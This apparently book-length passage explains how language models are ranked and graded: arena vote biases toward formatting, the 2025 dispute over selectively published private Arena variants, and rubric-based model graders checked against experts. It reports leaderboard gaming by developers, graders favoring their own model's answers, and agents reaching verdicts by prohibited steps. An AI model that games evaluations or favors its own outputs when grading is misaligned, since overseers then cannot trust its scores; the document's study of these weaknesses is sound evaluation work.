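*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this method to Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. The study used about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models and left out ties. Some visitors kept chatting after voting, so the researchers measured only the text visible at the time of the vote.

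The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation of the difference, a typical amount. A 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
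| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features often occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and bold text, so the estimate for a feature measured alone includes some of the others' effects. In the last column, the figure for lists could easily be due to chance. The results for bold text and vocabulary variety held up best when the researchers changed the method. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. Readability scores added little.

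Bold text predicted votes much better when the visitor had sent only one message. With all features included, it raised the odds by 15.8% in those conversations and by 3.1% in longer ones. Visitors who have seen a model follow up on its own answer may rely less on layout. But visitors choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

With every feature included, the adjustment moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, falls 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rises 43. By default, Compar:IA's public leaderboard corrects only for length and formatting. On July 27, 2026, switching this correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

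### What the adjustment can remove

A positive weight on bold text doesn't prove that bold text wins votes. Suppose voters always recognize the right answer and ignore formatting. If right answers also tend to be better formatted, perhaps because a model that has solved a problem can organize the solution, well-formatted answers will win more often. The formula has no term for correctness, so the formatting weights include some of its effect. The adjustment then takes points away from answers that won because they were right.

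Suppose instead that voters can't judge correctness and pick the answer with more bold text. The weight is again positive, but here the adjustment removes a real bias. Both kinds of voter could produce the same votes, so no analysis of the votes alone can distinguish them. Vocabulary variety is especially hard to classify. Zilinskas and colleagues note that technical terms raise it, and an answer that names procainamide and the accessory pathway is more specific as well as more varied.

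They compared the rankings with capability tests that don't use votes. If the adjustment mostly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should match these tests better. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven tests they used, though every difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 were not among the models matched to the index, so this comparison can't show whether their large moves were justified.

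Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running an arena experiment that varies the formatting but keeps the content fixed. This is the paired-wording test applied to layout instead of tone. Domain experts could also label the answers in a sample of battles for correctness, which would then be added to the formula as another term. If the weight on bold text then falls to nearly zero, layout was a proxy for correctness. If the weight stays the same, voters were responding to the layout itself or to some other quality correlated with it.

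Even a perfect adjustment can't supply knowledge the voters lacked. If they can't see the error in the diltiazem answer, removing the effect of its headings leaves a vote that is close to random. An adjusted score estimates what people would prefer if the layouts were equal, and they may still prefer wrong answers.

### Imitation models and the limits of crowd ratings

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that had outside evidence in addition to raters' votes. The researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, many of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's own on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

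The researchers also tested the models' knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, the larger base model, LLaMA-13B, scored 20 before the training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Tests of coding and general knowledge showed no improvement either.

The training mainly changed presentation. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

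The crowdworkers judged answers to different questions from those in the tests, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Some of the fall from 20 to 15 may also come from the conversational style of the training data, which suits a short-answer test poorly. It is more telling that the scores didn't rise at all while the ratings came close to ChatGPT's. Imitation improved the models' factual answers only when the researchers trained them on thousands of questions like those in the test, which raised LLaMA-13B's score to 27.

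GPT-4 also graded the outputs in this study, and its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers', so replacing the crowdworkers with the model would not have exposed the problem.

### The 2025 dispute over Arena submissions

The imitation models gained high ratings as a by-product of copying, but a developer can also aim for high ratings directly. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of the Arena leaderboard, but Meta released a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the site. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that tuning a version to reach the top had been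 "relatively easy" and that the released one ranked lower.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem affected more than one entry. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release of Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A developer could see all of its variants' scores and publish only the best one.

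The best of several variants' scores tends to be too high, even when the variants are identical. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, so luck typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

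LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so their scores did not differ meaningfully. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher of two such scores still gains from luck.

They also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

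New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding the variant whose style voters like best, because the new voters like that style too. LMArena regards this second part as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. But if voters can't check the answers, the winning variant may be best only in its formatting, and right no more often than the other 26.

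Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which developers can use for training. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't carry over to human votes because the benchmark has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as its judge. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

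### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, such as to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a ranking before the release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if they differ. These rules deal with lucky scores and substituted models, but a developer can still choose the variant that voters like best.

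The operator has also changed how often each model appears in battles. Under its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), models with higher scores appeared more often. Under the current policy, the chances are "typically uniform", with some adjustments.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further corrections from May 2026, when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. In these battles, voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry formula, as one would for bold text. The correction for position is easier to defend than one for formatting, because an answer's position on the screen does not affect its quality.

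For longer tasks, the operator no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on user behavior in real working sessions, such as whether users download the files a model makes, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. This behavior provides more information than a single vote, but users may still download a file if they can't tell that it contains an error.

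### Expert and occupational rankings

Arena also publishes rankings for difficult questions and for particular fields. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, about 5.5% of prompts count as expert. A language model labels a prompt as expert if its text reads like the work of someone with expertise. Another model assigns prompts to 23 occupational fields, eight of which have their own leaderboards.

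The expert ranking separates the leading models more clearly. Among the top 30, scores spanned 84 points on expert prompts and an average of 56 in random samples with the same number of votes. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. A 105-point lead means Opus would beat Grok about 65% of the time.

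Some of this probably comes from the questions. Two models that recommend films equally well may differ greatly on a hard proof. People who write expert questions may also be better at judging the answers. But nobody checks who the voters are for either ranking. A student who pastes in an exam problem submits an expert prompt without being able to grade the solution, and a specialist may ask a question because they don't know the answer.

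The occupational rankings are further from expert judgment because they sort votes only by subject. If a relative asks about a heart patient and prefers the longer answer, that vote counts toward the ranking for medicine and healthcare. In November 2025, LMArena listed GPT-4o among the high-scoring models in that field, although the model lost many points when the ranking counted only expert prompts.

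LMArena compared its expert ranking with that of GDPval, where professionals grade the work, and found a similar order. In both, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 came first and GPT-4o last, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with LMArena's voters. The similarity is encouraging, but only five models appeared in both rankings.

Knowing the voters' professions would help. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had this information for more than 100,000 battles on a rival arena run by Scale, and found in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that a user's profession strongly affects which models they prefer, even apart from the topic. A ranking from cardiologists' votes on cardiology questions would be much better evidence about correctness than one from all votes on medical questions.

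### What a vote-based rank measures

A model's score estimates how often a site's visitors prefer its answers to other models' answers, on whatever questions they happen to ask. The score is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for the general public, because its customers will also have to read the answers and want to keep using the chatbot. The score is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong, even if the voters never make a mistake.

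Suppose model A gets 5% of questions wrong and model B gets 10% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Exactly one of them is right in 14% of battles (A in 9.5%, B in 4.5%). Assume voters always pick the right answer in these battles. In nearly all of the other 86%, both answers are right, so voters reasonably choose the one they find more pleasant to read. If they split evenly, A wins 52.5% of all battles and leads by 17 rating points. If B's answers are better laid out and win 55% of the other 86%, A wins only 48.2% of all battles. B then leads by about 13 points, although it makes twice as many errors. Domain experts who labeled the same answers would find A right in about two thirds of the battles where only one model was right.

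## Building a model grader

Votes from the public are weak evidence of which answers are right, and expert verdicts cost too much to collect for every answer. A model grader lets a developer apply a small amount of expert time to thousands of answers. The developer has to decide what the grader sees, whether it scores answers singly or in pairs, who writes the criteria, whether the grader applies them all at once, and which model to use.

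### What the grader sees

The simplest grader receives only the question and the answer. This setup takes no expert time, but the grader has to detect the diltiazem error from what it learned in training.

If the developer gives the grader sources, it can compare the answer with them instead, but someone still has to choose the right ones. For example, a guideline chapter on ordinary atrial fibrillation would lead the grader to accept diltiazem.

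A reference answer saves the grader this step, because an expert has already applied the sources to the question. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, pairs each question with an official answer. Two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the legal documents. They report that this required no special legal expertise, and their verdicts agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model grader accepted only 3% of the answers they had marked incorrect, but it also rejected 15% of those they had marked correct. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the official one but less detailed. As a result, GPT-4o scored 62% with the model grader, compared with 72% from the researchers. A developer can make the grader less strict by stating which details an answer must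 contain.

Graders sometimes ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested graders with reference answers that contradicted their training, and the graders often failed to follow them. The conflicts were artificial, and the test covered only question answering. But a grader most needs the cardiologist's reference answer when it has learned something false about diltiazem. A developer can check for this problem by altering a few reference answers and seeing whether the verdicts change accordingly.

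Another option is to show the grader some answers with the marks experts gave them. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, does this to keep its grader close to professional standards.

When the answer is a file, the grader also needs tools to open it. GDPval's automated grader can run Python but has no internet access, and it handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 open tasks as ungradable for such reasons, including three that require programming languages other than Python.

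Sometimes the grader needs to check how the model reached its answer. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of their correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had prohibited. A grader given only the verdicts would have passed all of these.

### Single scores or comparisons

Pairwise comparison needs a second answer, and a professional's work is a natural choice. GDPval uses professionals' work, so a model's win rate shows how often experts prefer its work to a professional's. But a win rate doesn't show how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning the work was harmful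 or dangerously wrong. A developer who wants to know how often a model recommends something dangerous needs single-answer scores.

A grader can score each criterion as yes or no, or it can give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports written by AI agents, tried both and measured agreement with human verdicts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight. Graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was possible. Much of this difference comes from the extra category, since random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three. The better argument for yes-or-no criteria is that when two graders disagree about one, an expert can usually find the ambiguous word and fix it.

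### A rubric for the heart patient

The table shows two rubrics for the question about the patient with atrial fibrillation and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. Both cover the same material, but someone who knows no cardiology can use only the second.

| Vague criterion | Checkable criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable treatment | Recommends procainamide, ibutilide or cardioversion | +5 |
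| Warns of risks | Advises against at least one of diltiazem, verapamil, adenosine or a beta-blocker | +3 |
| Explains the reasoning | States that impulses can bypass the atrioventricular node | +2 |
| Is unsafe | Recommends diltiazem, verapamil, adenosine or a beta-blocker (a warning against one does not count) | −10 |

With the vague rubric, a non-expert rater would probably give the long answer most of the points because it recommends a treatment with exact doses, explains the condition and lists the vital signs to watch. With the checkable rubric, the long answer gets −10 and the short one gets 8 out of 10, losing only the points for explanation.

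The wording needs care even here. Without the note in the last row, a grader that searched for "diltiazem" would penalize the short answer for naming the drug, even though the answer advises against it. A layperson also may not know that metoprolol is a beta-blocker, so the cardiologist should add that the names of these drugs end in "-olol".

Having an expert write a rubric or reference answer in advance takes less of their time than having them grade every answer, but the grader can then use only what the expert wrote down. Suppose a cardiologist's rubric gives five points for treatment but has no criterion for the dose, and an answer recommends procainamide at ten times the safe dose. A grader following the rubric would award the five points and have no reason to look for the error, which a cardiologist reading the answer would notice.

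The opposite failure is penalizing a correct answer that the cardiologist did not expect. If a new guideline approves another drug, an answer that recommends it loses five points until someone updates the list. An answer that uses the term "synchronized DC shock" instead of "cardioversion" may also lose five points, although the treatment is the same.

Developers can limit both problems by writing the rubric after reading some real answers and letting graders flag answers that the criteria don't seem to fit. The expert then reads the flagged answers and amends the rubric. Flagging works better with a model grader that knows some medicine than with a layperson, who would see nothing odd about the dose.

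### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics written for a specific question take much more work than general ones. *Xpertbench*, for example, uses 15 to 40 weighted criteria for each task, all written by experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that question-specific rubrics also work far better.

A model can write criteria much more cheaply. In one procedure from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the grader reads only the question, outlines what a strong answer should cover, lists likely mistakes and then writes four to seven questions for checking answers. If the grader doesn't know that the syndrome changes the treatment, its outline may well include diltiazem, and the rubric would then reward the dangerous answer. *Xpertbench* warns that graders may also favor a style like their own when the criteria also come from a model.

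*RubricBench* (2026) tested self-written rubrics by asking graders to choose between two answers. The graders did worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and extra computation did not close the gap. A lack of knowledge could explain this, since more thinking does not supply a fact that the model never learned.

A third approach is to have a model extract the criteria from published guidelines, as in *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark. Each criterion then has a source that a physician can check. The method should work well for the heart patient, whose treatment the guidelines cover, but it can't help with questions the guidelines leave open.

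Rubric writers should test their wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of medical and research rubrics, a simple predictor given only a criterion's text did better than chance at guessing the grader's verdict. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, which could explain this result even if the grader was right. But if rewording a criterion without changing its meaning changes the verdicts, the wording is at fault.

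### One request or many, and to which model

A developer can have the grader apply the whole rubric in one request or send a separate request for each criterion. One request is cheaper, but separate requests should reduce the halo effect seen in human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests as its main method for this reason. Malaquias Jr. (2026) adds in *Prosa* that combining many qualities into one number requires a strong model, whereas judging one criterion is simpler.

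The number of requests grows quickly when each criterion gets its own request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this method to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results, which took 41,180 requests, or about 12 per Overview.

Specific criteria can make an expensive grader unnecessary. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, compared candidate graders with two experts who marked the same answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. The average kappa between grader and expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589, so GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. The developers chose o4-mini because it cost less.

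A strong grader matters more when quality is harder to put into words. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak graders could not tell expert writing from a model's, even with rubrics that worked for stronger graders. Good answers also seem to be harder to grade. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on research reports from three systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.654 on reports from the weakest system and 0.398 on reports from the best, where a developer would most want a reliable verdict.

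Telling the grader to act as an expert is easy, but it gives the grader no new facts about the subject, and the results are uneven. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), this instruction raised agreement with dietitians and mental health specialists on overall preference by four points, but lowered agreement on the clarity of mental health answers from 70% to 40%.

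### RAND's test of five methods

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, compared five ways to build a grader that scores one answer at a time. The simplest, called single rubric, puts the instructions, the experts' scoring guide and the answer into one request.

The other methods add steps. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a description of the grader's role. In the list-of-items method, the grader checks each item on the experts' list in a separate request, and a program adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, a model divides a general rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights. In prompt optimization, the DSPy software searches for the wording that produces the smallest errors. The last two methods need practice examples, which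 the researchers generated with models because expert-graded answers were scarce.

The researchers used four sets of expert-graded material:

- 235 persuasive essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6;
- 48 answers to biology questions, written by the small model Mistral-7B and graded by three biologists with doctorates;
- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6;
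- 596 responses to harmful requests, scored by how many of three people judged that the model had complied.

They calculated the error for each answer as the distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, divided by the length of the scale. An average error of 0.134 on the essays is about two thirds of a point. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of five models they tried as graders.

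| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA ordering | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| List of items | not used | 0.144 | 0.086 | not used |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | not used | not used | 0.235 |
| Non-experts, same rubric | 0.159 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |

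The single rubric was best or nearly best on every set. The more elaborate methods did not always do harm, but they sometimes failed badly. With the optimized prompt, four of the five models had the same error on DNA ordering (0.188), so the prompt may have led them to give nearly every record the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimization overfitted the prompt to the artificial examples.

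The paper's summary reports that the single-rubric method reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline graders for that figure, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, also received a single rubric, so the improvement comes from using better models. The evidence for using a simple method is the table's comparison of methods within the same model.

#### Non-experts with the same rubric

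Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays after a short training exercise. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology each graded all 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1 had a lower average error than the non-experts on both sets.

Some of the gap could be due to which three people took part. When the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points on biology, which was not. The same control lowered the estimated non-expert error on biology from 0.187 to 0.137, so the three people must have differed considerably. The researchers calculated that the biology test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, so its result doesn't show that the model and the non-experts were equally good.

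The difference in time and cost is much clearer. The non-experts each took four to five hours to grade fewer than 50 answers, at up to $60 an hour, or around $5 to $6 an answer. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Even at crowdworking rates, people would cost over 400 times as much as the model. These estimates exclude the time experts spent writing the rubric, which people and models both needed.

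Three people per task are too few to represent non-expert raters in general. The report's main text says the instructions discouraged web searches, but an appendix says the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The grader models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost and variable output.

The choice of answers matters more than the age of the graders. School pupils wrote the essays, and a weak model wrote the biology answers. GPT-4.1 could probably have written better essays and answers, which makes errors easier for it to recognize. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a grader judges work it could not have produced, such as a specialist's report or a stronger model's output. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check a grader against domain experts before relying on it.

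### When splitting the rubric helps

Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric for all five graders, on both the essays and the harmful requests. Separate criteria have worked well in other studies. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health advice, compared a grader that gave overall scores under general principles with one that answered a set of yes-or-no questions. The second agreed much more closely with six medical experts, with a kappa of 0.787 compared with 0.431. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), models marked students' work on 103 criteria in economics and medical education. For 91 of them, replacing one human rater with the best model did not lower agreement within the group.

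These results conflict less than they seem to. RAND's decomposition started from a rubric for one overall score, and a model generated the parts. The experts had never graded those parts, so there was no reason to expect them to add up to the experts' score. In the study of students' work, human raters had scored the same criteria as the models, and both totals were calculated from those scores. The two graders in *RubricsTree* had criteria that covered different things and also applied them differently, so splitting may explain only some of the gain.

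RAND's list-of-items method is a better test of separate requests because the items came from the experts. On biology, the errors of the three weaker graders fell, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's dropping from 0.263 to 0.155 and those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini dropping slightly. The errors of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose slightly. Apart from Haiku's, these differences could easily be due to chance. On DNA ordering, separate requests increased the error for all five graders.

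A sensible default is to give a capable grader all the experts' criteria in one request, and to try splitting them across separate requests if the grader is small or there are many criteria. If the experts gave only an overall score, the developer should not expect a model to recover the criteria behind it.

### HealthBench: physicians write, a model grades

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries helped build it. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it met or not met.

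GPT-4.1 grades each response, with a separate request for each criterion. The score is the share of available points that the response earns. Physicians work only on preparing the benchmark, so testing another model takes no more of their time. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) lists OpenAI's aims, which include capturing complex real-life situations and supporting trust in the results.

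OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison in 2026 and got 0.707. Both figures cover only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. The criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations contain most of the specific medical knowledge, but neither comparison included them.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that an answer's strengths can make up for its errors. Suppose a rubric offers 40 points and deducts 10 for recommending diltiazem. An answer that earns all 40 points but recommends the drug scores 30, or 75%, even though the drug could kill the patient. A developer can prevent this by automatically failing any answer that makes such an error. *GAPS* objects that the weights have no stated basis, so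 a reader can't tell why one error loses more points than another.

HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, appeared in April 2026. Physicians still write the criteria, but the grader is now GPT-5.4. A perfect score is 100, and the scoring now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses almost 6 points. The deduction partly offsets the advantage of long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion.

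### GDPval: experts compare, a model approximates

GDPval's tasks produce documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files that are hard to grade automatically, so Patwardhan and colleagues chose expert comparison as the main grading method. Experts in the relevant occupation see the request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, rank the work and explain their ranking in writing. The comparison is not fully blind, because models have recognizable habits and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

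Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls the cost of expert grading prohibitive for anyone without OpenAI's money. OpenAI therefore offers a public automated grader, built on GPT-5, which makes pairwise comparisons like the experts. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

The five-point gap looks small partly because of how OpenAI counts agreement. A tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The useful range is therefore about 50% to 71%, and the automated grader's score is roughly three quarters of the way up it. The grader agreed with experts less often on capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favor their own answers. When OpenAI presented GDPval at a conference in 2026,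 Patwardhan and colleagues still described expert preference as the grading method and the automated grader as a supplement.

### The Remote Labor Index: people judge the whole

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and product designs. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried a detailed rubric for each project. The rubrics often fell short, especially in design, because work could meet every criterion and still fail professional standards.

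The researchers now ask trained evaluators for one overall judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the model's files as the commissioned work. The evaluator compares them with the files of the professional who did the job. A score of 1 means the client would reject the model's work, 2 means it is as good as the professional's, and 3 means it is better. Three evaluators judge each project, the majority decides, and the share of projects with a 2 or 3 is the model's automation rate. They also audited every success, since a few false acceptances would greatly inflate a rate near zero.

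Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the evaluators were reliable, because the best system at the time completed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% would also agree about 94% of the time. The evaluations took 11 minutes on average. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex, and they suggest countering this by using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

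In July 2026, the benchmark's developers tested whether a model could take over the grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agent that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The developers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier systems, as human graders had. They then used it to grade two newer models.

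| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automation rate, model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argues that graders fail here because they are weak at the same computer skills as the models they grade.

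The model grader still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The developers therefore consider it useful for tracking relative progress, but they still use human evaluators to measure the automation rate. Calibration on weak models did not carry over to stronger ones, so a developer who uses such a grader needs new human verdicts whenever the models improve.

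## Checking a model grader against experts

The Remote Labor Index's model grader was too lenient on newer models, which its developers noticed only because human evaluators had judged the same models. Anyone who relies on a model grader needs a similar check, in which domain experts and the grader mark the same answers.

### Choosing the answers and labeling them

The sample should include answers from every model that the grader will score. A purely random sample often contains too few wrong answers to measure the false acceptance rate precisely. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers include about ten wrong ones. A grader that passes four of those ten has a measured false acceptance rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

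The developer can add hard and borderline cases to the random sample, such as answers to questions that models often get wrong or answers with scores near the pass mark. These cases make the grader look worse than it would in ordinary use, so the developer should measure overall agreement on the random sample alone.

At least two or three experts should label each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the grader decided. With only one label per answer, the developer can't tell whether a disagreement is the grader's mistake or the expert's. Experts can differ widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites a case in which 23 human graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

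Agreement among the experts shows how much agreement to expect from the grader. For instance, GPT-4.1's kappa on PRBench would look mediocre if the two experts had agreed with each other even slightly more. If the experts disagree about many answers, the rubric probably needs revising before anyone tests the grader.

The developer then compares the grader with the experts, separately for each criterion and each evaluated model. Suppose the grader agrees with the experts on 90% of model A's answers and 70% of model B's. The 80% average would not show that B's score is much less trustworthy. If most of the errors are false acceptances, B's score is also too high. The comparison should exclude answers that the developer used to improve the grader's instructions, because the instructions may fit only those answers.

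### Cohen's kappa

Suppose an expert and a grader each pass 85 of 100 answers, and they agree on 80.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes it** | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| **Expert fails it** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good. But if both had passed a random 85% of answers, they would still have agreed 74.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the grader has filled:

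kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. The figure is so low because the grader passes 10 of the 15 answers that the expert fails, a false acceptance rate of 67% (second row of the table).

Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right, it agrees with the expert 78% of the time and has a kappa of 0.52. If 95% are right, agreement rises to 88.5% but kappa falls to 0.29, even though the grader's two acceptance rates haven't changed. Kappas from samples with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and the developer should report both acceptance rates as well.

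Two related measures cover other kinds of data. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two graders, missing labels and ordered scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between graders.

### Agreement and repeatability in 21 graders

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders, using pairwise comparison throughout, and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels answers for objective correctness. The table shows four of the graders.

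| Grader | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
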